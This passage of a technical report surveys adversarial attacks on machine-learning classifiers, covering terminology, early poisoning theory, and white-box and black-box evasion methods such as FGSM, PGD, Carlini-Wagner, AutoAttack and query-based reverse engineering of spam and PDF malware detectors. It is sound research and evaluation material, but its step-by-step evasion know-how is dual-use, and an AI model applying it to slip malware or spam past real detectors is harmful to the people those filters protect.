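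White-box attacks show why probing is a poor test of whether an attack is exploratory. A spammer who has the toy filter's weights can work out which words to add without sending any test messages. If "exploratory" required probes, it would exclude the white-box attacks that researchers use to test classifiers against the worst case.

The 2010 definition of "exploratory" matches "evasion" in every row of the table, so anyone who learned the term from that one line could reasonably have taken the two for synonyms. The terms differ in the case of Goodfellow's attacker, who keeps resubmitting one misclassified image. This attacker exploits a misclassification but alters nothing, and both NIST documents describe evasion as manipulating the input.

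The 2019 draft also includes a "data access" attack that fits neither class. The attacker obtains part of the training data and uses it to train a substitute model to practise on. Tabassi and colleagues put this attack in the training phase, so it isn't exploratory, but it isn't causative either because it leaves the training unchanged. The 2006 definition might have covered it as "offline analysis".

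### When the difference matters

Using "exploratory" and "evasion" interchangeably is harmless when the only question is whether an attacker got a wrong label by changing the training data or by changing the input. This is the case in much of the research on spam and image classifiers, where the attacker is not trying to steal the model.

Using the two words interchangeably becomes misleading when someone is deciding what a test or a defence covers. Suppose a company tests its filter against reworded spam and announces that the filter resists exploratory attacks. Customers might conclude that attackers can't use the filter to find out whose mail it was trained on, which the company never tested.

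The defences differ as well. Tabassi and colleagues list both adversarial training and differential privacy as defences against attacks in the testing phase. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training set with their correct labels. It might teach the toy filter to block "cheap pills meeting agenda", but the private email's surname would still have a revealing weight. Differential privacy adds randomness so that the output depends very little on any single training record. This could hide the surname, which occurs in one message. It would change the weight of "meeting" much less, because that weight comes from 42 messages, so the spammer's disguise would probably still work.

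An attacker may also use both kinds of attack, first querying the model to build a copy and then using the copy to design an evading input. Calling the whole operation "evasion" obscures the first stage, when the defender might have noticed the queries.

The wide usage of "exploratory" is therefore the clearest. An exploratory attack is any attack that leaves training untouched and works through inputs or queries at test time. An evasion attack is an exploratory attack that aims to make the classifier mislabel an altered input. The rest of this report uses both terms this way, except in quotations.

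### Two meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" is similarly ambiguous. In the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attack focuses on a particular input, such as a rival's bid. In much of the work on images, the term means that the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier assigns.

Biggio and Roli keep the two apart by calling the choice of victim "attack specificity" and the choice of label "error specificity". They add a footnote about an earlier paper that had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the label, and decline to follow it because of the likely confusion. With road signs, the two choices combine like this:

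| | Any wrong label will do | The attacker wants "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| One particular stop sign | Make the car read it as anything but "stop" | Make the car read it as "speed limit" |
| Any sign | Make the car misread whichever signs it can | Make the car read every sign as "speed limit" |

The top left and bottom right cells are the confusing ones, because each is targeted in one sense and not in the other. This confusion doesn't arise with a two-class spam filter, because the only wrong label for spam is "legitimate". The attacker has no label to choose, so "targeted" can only refer to the victim. The second meaning, which refers to the attacker's choice of label, becomes useful once a classifier has many classes.

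The NIST documents use "targeted" in both senses. The glossary of the 2019 draft uses "targeted attack" for a chosen label, but defines an indiscriminate attack as one that can affect any sample, user or service. In the 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box evasion attack targeted when the attacker chooses the label, but call a poisoning attack targeted when it changes the predictions for a small number of chosen samples.

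In evasion, "targeted" means that the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Getting a stop sign read as "speed limit" is at least as hard as getting it read as anything other than "stop", since every success at the first is also a success at the second. A low success rate for "targeted evasion" may therefore only mean that the attacker was aiming for one label, when causing any error might have been easy. This comparison doesn't apply to targeted poisoning, where "targeted" describes whose input is misclassified. Writers can avoid the ambiguity by saying "instance-targeted" when the attacker has chosen a victim, as *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) does.

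### Kearns and Li

Researchers also disagree about how to classify one of the field's oldest results. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest known evasion attacks to Michael Kearns and Ming Li's 1988 work. Barreno and colleagues cite the 1993 journal version of that work and place it in all four causative cells of their table.

Kearns and Li's original paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, supports Barreno and colleagues. It studies an algorithm that learns a rule from examples. Each time the algorithm requests an example, it receives a genuine one with probability 1 − β and one of an adversary's choosing with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the algorithm's internal state, but can act only during training. Kearns and Li measure the finished classifier's error on examples from the original,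 uncorrupted distributions. In evasion, by contrast, the training data is clean and the adversary alters the test inputs.

Their limit of ε/(1 + ε), for a learner that must keep its error rate below ε, also depends entirely on corrupted training data. A simplified argument shows why. Suppose that newsletters make up a share ε of all mail, and that the learner can find out whether they are spam only from labelled newsletters. Genuine newsletters, correctly labelled, turn up in training at a rate of (1 − β)ε. The adversary uses every corrupted example to supply a newsletter with the wrong label, at a rate of β. The two rates are equal when

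$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The learner then sees both labels equally often and can only guess. If newsletters are 5% of mail, corrupting about 4.8% of the training examples is enough to cause this. A wrong guess mislabels every future newsletter, even though nobody has altered them.

Later theorists read the work in the same way. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines malicious noise as the arbitrary corruption of a random subset of the examples given to the learner. Nasty noise is worse because the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* counts Kearns and Li among the classic work on data poisoning, but adds that this work concerned only attacks on the overall error rate. Barreno and colleagues,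 by contrast, list the result under both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. The narrower reading seems closer to the original, where the adversary has no particular victim.

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Classing Kearns and Li's work as causative makes the theory about two decades older than that, since they credit Leslie Valiant with beginning the study of malicious errors in a 1985 paper. Still, 2006 may be right for the first attack on a real system. Kearns and Li attacked no such system, and the causes of error they mention are mostly accidents, such as a faulty teacher or unreliable transmission equipment. They included an adversary so that they would not have to assume the errors were well behaved.

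## How is an evading input found when the model is known?

For a linear classifier, a white-box attacker can calculate an evading input with one line of algebra. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature, and moves the input in small steps in the direction that lowers the score.

### The linear case

A linear classifier computes the score

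$$g(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

where w·x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant (zero in the toy spam filter). If the attacker adds a change δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ, whatever the input was. An input with a positive score reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −g(x).

Many different changes satisfy that equation, and which one is smallest depends on how the attacker measures size. In ordinary Euclidean distance, the shortest route runs straight at the boundary, so the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the limit is instead on how far any single feature may move, the attacker does best to move every feature by the full allowance, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The smallest changes are

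$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{(Euclidean distance)} \qquad\qquad \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{(shift per feature)}$$

Here ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose an input scores 5 and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The number of features then makes an enormous difference:

| Features | ‖w‖₂ | Euclidean distance | ‖w‖₁ | Shift per feature |
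|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 784 | 2.8 | 1.79 | 78.4 | 0.064 |

If the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, a shift of 12.5 is impossible, while few people would notice one of 0.064. The 784 tiny contributions add up. (In a real image some pixels are already fully black or white and can move only one way, so the attacker would have to shift the others somewhat further.)

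Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule. Shifting each of n features by ε in the direction that helps the attacker changes the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. This change grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. Moving each of the 784 features up or down by 0.064 at random typically changes the score by about 0.18, but the attacker needs a change of 5.

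### Four ways to measure a change

Most research uses one of four distances, called L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Take a change that raises one pixel by 0.1, lowers a second by 0.2 and raises a third by 0.2:

| Distance | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean distance | 0.3 |
| L∞ | Largest change to any feature | 0.2 |

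The choice of distance determines how an attack spreads its changes across features. With an L∞ budget, the attacker alters every pixel slightly, and with an L0 budget, a few pixels as much as their range allows. An attacker with an L1 budget and a linear target puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, as long as that feature's range allows it. In the example above, evasion requires an L1 change of 50 with either 4 or 784 features, so the extra features only help an attacker who is free to spread the change across them.

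For spam, L0 is a natural choice because it counts the words the spammer adds or removes. Adding "meeting" and "agenda" to "cheap pills" is an L0 change of 2. For images, researchers mostly use L2 and L∞ as rough measures of how different two pictures look. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use L0, L2 and L∞ but warn that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

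### The 2013 gradient attack

When the boundary is curved, the best direction changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to recalculate it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) gave a method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. Earlier methods covered only linear classifiers and those in which one of the two classes forms a convex region.

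The attacker starts from a malicious input, x⁰, and solves

$$\min_x \;\; \hat g(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

The first term, ĝ, is the classifier's score, or an estimate of it from a surrogate model if the attacker can't see the real one. Biggio and colleagues push this score as low as the distance limit allows, because a slight change to the threshold could let the defender catch an input that evades the classifier by only just crossing the boundary.

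The second term estimates how densely legitimate examples cluster around x. The x_i are n legitimate examples that the attacker has collected. The function k is large when x is close to x_i and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by h. Subtracting this term pulls the input towards legitimate data, and λ sets the strength of the pull.

The pull toward legitimate data is useful because following the gradient of the score alone can fail. The attacker may get stuck at a local minimum where the score is still positive. The path can also lead into a region with almost no training data, where training did not constrain the score. A surrogate's low score there is poor evidence of what the real classifier would do. Moving toward legitimate data reduces both risks, but the route is less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

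The search itself repeats a few operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective at the current input.
2. Move the input a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x⁰, project it, meaning move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop when a step no longer lowers the objective by more than a tiny amount.

With Euclidean distance, projection scales the change down to the limit. If the limit is 10 and the input has moved 12 from its starting point, the attacker multiplies the change by 10/12.

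Some features can take only whole-number values, so a gradient step that ends at 2.3 keywords doesn't give a valid input. Biggio and colleagues instead choose the permitted neighbour that lowers the objective and is closest to the direction of the gradient step. Evaluating every nearby permitted input would take a lot of computation.

They first tried the attack on handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, on 100 images of 3s and 7s. Then they altered a 3 that the SVM had classified correctly. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels. The limit was 5,000 levels, an average of 6.4 out of 255 for each of the 784 pixels. Without the density term, the attack soon made the SVM label the image a 7, although it hardly looked like one. With λ set to 10, the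 score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a blend of a 3 and a 7.

In the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of keywords that describe a file's structure, such as /Comment and /OpenAction. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split them at random into training and test halves five times, and averaged the results. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they only allowed counts to increase. The budget was the number of added keywords, from 0 to 50. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files, and measured how many malicious files got through.

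An attacker with perfect knowledge had these results:

| Detector | Without the density term | With the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Nearly always succeeded with 5 to 10 keywords | Succeeded less often |
| SVM with a curved boundary (RBF kernel) | Needed more keywords than for the linear SVM | Succeeded much more often in the main comparison |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | Usually failed | Succeeded far more often |

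The linear SVM was evaded so quickly because its gradient is the same everywhere. The attacker kept adding the keyword whose weight helped evasion most, usually /Linearized, which is common in legitimate files. The density term only diverted the attack from this direction.

The neural network that Biggio and colleagues attacked seemed robust at first, largely because the attack was failing. The network's output g was a number between 0 and 1, and the gradient of such an output contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. The score was therefore almost flat for most malicious files, and the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term gave the attack a direction to follow, and the network no longer looked secure. Later researchers ran into the same problem with much larger networks.

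Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a surrogate classifier on 100 files that the target had labelled. Without the density term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a review of attacks on PDF detectors, says these experiments were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time, contrary to an earlier report. However, the attack operated on keyword counts, and a real attacker must also produce a file that still does harm.

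### Adversarial examples in deep networks

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a label of their choice. They called the results "adversarial examples". For an image x with m pixel values, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is

$$\min_r \;\|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

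The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, because a label either changes or doesn't and so gives no gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the network's loss, a number that shrinks as the network's output approaches label l:

$$\min_r \;\; c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

They solved this with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that uses a function's slope and an estimate of its curvature. The constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets relative to producing the label, and they searched over values of c to find a small change that still produced the label.

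The method found an adversarial example for every image tested. It made AlexNet, then one of the best image classifiers, label pictures of unrelated objects as "ostrich". Across 64 examples, pixel values changed by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. People could hardly see these changes, whereas the PDF attack had needed visible additions to a file.

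Szegedy and colleagues tested whether random noise would cause as many errors as adversarial changes. On one digit classifier, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel caused an error on every image, while random noise of 0.3, nearly five times as large, caused errors on 4.3%.

### One step, then many

L-BFGS was slow, because each adversarial example required solving a series of optimisation problems. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced them with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

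$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

J is the loss for the correct label y, θ is the network's parameters, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker raises each pixel by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise. This treats the network as if it were linear near x and applies the best L∞ attack on a linear classifier. The step is optimal for logistic regression, which is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

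The method also worked on neural networks, though less completely. With the same ε of 0.25, a digit-recognising network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of that size is large for most pictures, but these digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

FGSM can miss because the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the far edge of the budget. An invented score with two features shows how:

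$$g(x_1,x_2) = 1 - x_1 + 0.2x_2 - x_1x_2$$

The attacker starts at (0, 0), may move each feature by up to 1, and wants a score below zero. At the start, raising x₁ and lowering x₂ both reduce the score. A single full step therefore goes to (1, −1), where the score is still 0.8. An attacker who takes steps of 0.5 and recalculates the gradient each time does better:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
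| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 |

Raising x₂ helps the attacker once x₁ exceeds 0.2, so the attacker switches to raising it at the second step. At the third step x₁ would have reached 1.5, so the attacker projects it back to 1.

This is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

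$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, L the loss, S the set of permitted changes and Π the projection. For an L∞ budget, projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The basic idea wasn't new. The 2013 attack had also followed a gradient and projected the result, and Kurakin and others had already repeated FGSM in small steps. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points within the budget, and argued that PGD could stand in for every attack that uses only gradients.

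Their evidence came from running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any other gradient-based attack, but conceded that there might be rare, much worse inputs that PGD would not find.

The extra steps mattered most on adversarially trained networks. One such network classified 87.3% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With pixel changes limited to 8 brightness levels, FGSM cut its accuracy to 56.1%, 7 steps of PGD to 50.0% and 20 steps to 45.8%. Testing with FGSM alone would have considerably overstated this network's robustness.

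Mądry and colleagues also found an impossible result in an earlier paper, which had tested a defence only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change, which they expected to work better with a different objective. Their L2 attack solves

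$$\min_\delta \;\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z is the network's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The function f measures how far the strongest other class is ahead of t. Once t leads by a margin of κ, f stops falling, and the attacker can only improve the objective by shrinking the change to the input. Setting κ to 0 gives the smallest change, while a larger κ makes the network misclassify the input with higher confidence.

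To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh u + 1), which always lies in that range, and searched over u. They chose c, the weight on the misclassification term, by binary search. They also compared seven objectives for that term. Cross-entropy loss, the usual choice, needed about a quarter more change on average than the objective they adopted.

They built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs, dividing the logits by a constant such as 100 during training. At test time the second network skips this division, so its logits are about 100 times larger than usual. The probabilities then round to 0 or 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so several existing attacks had no gradient to follow.

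Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of the images by working with the logits directly. The earlier attacks had failed because the score was flat, as with the PDF detector. The defence made the attack somewhat harder, raising the average L2 change for a randomly chosen label on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but the change was still too small to see.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, FGSM made the classifier assign a target label, chosen at random beforehand, to only 2% of images, while Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack always succeeded. The repeated version of FGSM succeeded on 99%, so most of the improvement came from taking more than one step. Carlini and Wagner's attack improved on the repeated version mainly by needing a smaller change to the image.

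### Smallest change or highest confidence

Some of these attacks search for the smallest change to an input that gives it a wrong label, while others set a fixed limit on the size of the change and search for the most confident mistake within it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls these "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget" attacks, respectively.

| Attack | Aim | Distance in the original experiments |
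|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Lowest score within a budget | L1 |
| L-BFGS | Smallest change | L2 |
| FGSM | Highest loss within a budget | L∞ |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest change, with an optional margin κ | L0, L2 and L∞ |
| PGD | Highest loss within a budget | Mainly L∞ |

In the 784-feature example, an attacker who makes the smallest change that evades the classifier shifts each feature by 0.064, which brings the score just below zero. An attacker who shifts each feature by the full budget of 0.1 brings the score to −2.84. If the defender then lowers the threshold to −1, the classifier catches the first attacker's input but still misses the second's. An attacker who gets only one attempt therefore has good reason to use the whole budget.

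Smallest-change attacks give a researcher more information than PGD, which has to be run again for each budget. If a smallest-change attack finds that 30 of 100 correctly classified images can be misclassified with a change of 0.02 or less, the classifier will get at least those 30 wrong at a budget of 0.02. The researcher can use the same results to get a figure for every other budget.

### Standard attacks in 2025 and 2026

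L-BFGS is now mostly of historical interest, and FGSM is used mainly as a quick baseline. The usual benchmark for image classifiers is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) developed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because PGD often failed when people used it to test their own defences.

The fixed step size was one reason for the failures. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best input found so far.

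The other reason was the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, but it can reduce the gradient of this loss to zero, as defensive distillation did. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the logits are 1,000, 700 and 400, so the scale of the logits no longer matters.

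In their comparison on 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. APGD reduced it only slightly further, to 54.00% and 48.53%.

AutoAttack runs APGD with each of the two losses, a smallest-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses queries instead of gradients, so it still works when the gradient is useless. The user has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to over 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than was published in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

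*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard, and RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, relies on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual budgets, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
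| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

PGD remains common alongside AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls PGD with random restarts the standard reference attack for L∞, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) relies mainly on 50-step PGD with a single restart for its evaluation. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD by default and checks the results with AutoAttack and with 100-step versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

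Many researchers trim the standard test, AutoAttack, to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests on a quarter of the images. As a result, its accuracy figures are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses only FGSM and PGD, and reaches mostly the same conclusions as with AutoAttack. Such shortcuts seem reasonable for comparing ordinary networks but are riskier for testing a new defence that might flatten the gradient.

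The name of an attack doesn't fully specify the test either. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same limit on computation, and scored each by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of them had found. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers with an L∞ budget, a version of APGD scored 97.6% and FGSM 62.9%. But two implementations of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2% on ImageNet with L2, apparently because they used different losses. The Carlini-Wagner attack did poorly with L∞, though the computation limit gave it far fewer steps than it normally takes.

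Scionis and colleagues want to replace AutoAttack's single budget with a set of smallest-change attacks that covers every budget. They tested the set on 13 classifiers they had not used to choose it. It matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. They also found that the ranking of defences depends on the budget. When they changed the L2 budget from its usual value on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places.

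## How can a classifier be evaded when the model is hidden?

A black-box attacker cannot see the classifier's gradients, but can query it and use each output to choose the next query. The attacker can also train a surrogate model and look for inputs that evade it, because inputs that evade one model often evade others.

### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the earlier assumption that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses, has one input that it flags and one that it accepts, and can submit any other input to see its label. The attacker also has an ideal input, xᵃ, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

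$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

The number a_i is the cost of changing feature i. Removing a product's name from an advertisement would cost more than removing most other words. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest input that the classifier accepts:

$$\text{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

where c(x) = 0 means that classifier c accepts x. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if some algorithm always finds an accepted input with this minimal cost, using a reasonable number of queries. "Reasonable" means that the number grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and in the length of a full description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. If the algorithm only gets within a factor k of the minimal cost, the family is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker can therefore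 succeed without learning the whole model.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, the main tool is the line search. The attacker draws a straight line from a flagged input to an accepted one, and the label must change somewhere along it. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining segment, so twenty queries narrow it to less than a millionth of its original length.

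Line searches also reveal the relative weights of the features. Suppose a hidden classifier flags any input for which 4x₁ + x₂ is above 8, and the attacker has found the boundary point (1, 4). Lowering x₂ by 1 moves the input to the accepted side. The attacker then raises x₁ and finds by line search that the label changes back after an increase of 0.25. Since 0.25 of x₁ offsets 1 of x₂, x₁ has four times the weight. The attacker never learns the absolute size of the weights but doesn't need it, because doubling the weights and the threshold would leave every label the same.

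If both features cost the same to change, the attacker should change only x₁. The attacker can get an ideal input of (3, 2) past the classifier by lowering either x₁ by 1.5 or x₂ by 6. Lowd and Meek proved that changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost comes as close to the minimal cost as the attacker likes. At ten to twenty queries per feature, learning the weights of 784 features takes roughly 8,000 to 16,000 queries.

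Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so there is no midpoint to query. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. An attacker can still disguise spam with few changes. The attacker starts from a legitimate email, treating it as a heavily altered version of the spam, then repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two changes with a single different one, keeping each step only if the filter still accepts the message. When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If another accepted message had fewer than half as many, one of its changes would lower the score by more than two of the current changes combined, so replacing those two with it would have worked.

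Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model. The attacker could add or remove words from a list, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The medians were:

| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
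| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common words | 12 | 10,000 |

The worst disguise required 50% more word changes than the minimum, well below the 100% the theory allows. However, these figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed a label. Sending 10,000 test emails to disguise one advertisement is also conspicuous. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew something about filters would need far fewer queries.

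### Evasion without reverse-engineering

When the features are continuous, an attacker can evade a classifier without learning its weights. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed this for classifiers in which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a fixed distance of some centre. The number of queries needed to map the boundary of a general convex class can grow exponentially with the number of features, but an evader needs only one good point on the other side.

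When the flagged class is convex and the attacker measures changes by L1 distance, the sum of their sizes, the attacker can run a binary search on the distance C from the ideal input. For each C, the attacker queries the ideal input with one feature raised by C, then with the same feature lowered by C, and repeats this for every feature. With 784 features, this takes up to 1,568 queries. If the classifier flags all of these inputs, it must also flag every input within distance C, because all such inputs lie between the ones queried. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evading input at distance C. Either way, the attacker learns whether to try a larger or smaller C next.

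To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal cost, the attacker needs

$$L_\varepsilon = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where C⁻ and C⁺ are the upper and lower limits on the minimal cost at the start. If these are a factor of 1,000 apart and the attacker will settle for a cost 10% above the minimum, seven rounds are enough, or at most 10,976 queries for 784 features. In general, this method takes on the order of L_ε·D queries for D features, and a refined version takes on the order of L_ε + √L_ε·D. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee the result with fewer than D queries, so there is limited room for improvement.

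If the accepted class is the convex one, the attacker can use a randomised search that needs on the order of D⁵ queries, where D is the number of features. This is efficient in theory, but with 784 features it means on the order of 300 trillion queries.

The attack breaks down when the flagged class is convex and the attacker measures changes by Euclidean distance. Flagged replies to all 1,568 queries at cost C then guarantee only that the classifier flags everything within C/28 of the ideal input (28 is the square root of 784). The cheapest evasion could be anywhere between C/28 and C. Nelson and colleagues proved that no other set of queries does much better in the worst case. Any method must use at least

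$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries, which for a tolerance of 10% and 784 features is more than 10²⁹⁷. They proved a similar exponential limit for L∞, the largest change to any one feature, when the attacker wants to be within a factor of two of the minimum.

These limits protect a defender less than they seem to. They apply to the classifier in the family that is hardest to evade, and a linear classifier is still easy to evade because the attacker can recover its weights and calculate the smallest change needed. An attacker may also accept a change several times larger than the minimum. For neural networks, usually neither class is convex, so neither the guarantees nor the impossibility results apply.

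### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many services return scores as well as labels. In a score-based attack, the attacker uses them to estimate the gradient and then runs a white-box method such as PGD on the estimate. The simplest estimate changes one feature at a time:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{g(x+h e_i) - g(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

where e_i stands for a change to feature i alone and h is small. This takes two queries per feature, so a single gradient for a 784-pixel digit costs 1,568 queries, and 20 steps of PGD cost 31,360. ImageNet photographs have over 150,000 features, according to *QEBA* (2020), a paper on black-box attacks, which puts one gradient at more than 300,000 queries.

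One way to economise, which *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes, is to group features and estimate their gradients together. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the features at once in random directions:

$$\widehat{\nabla F}(x) = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

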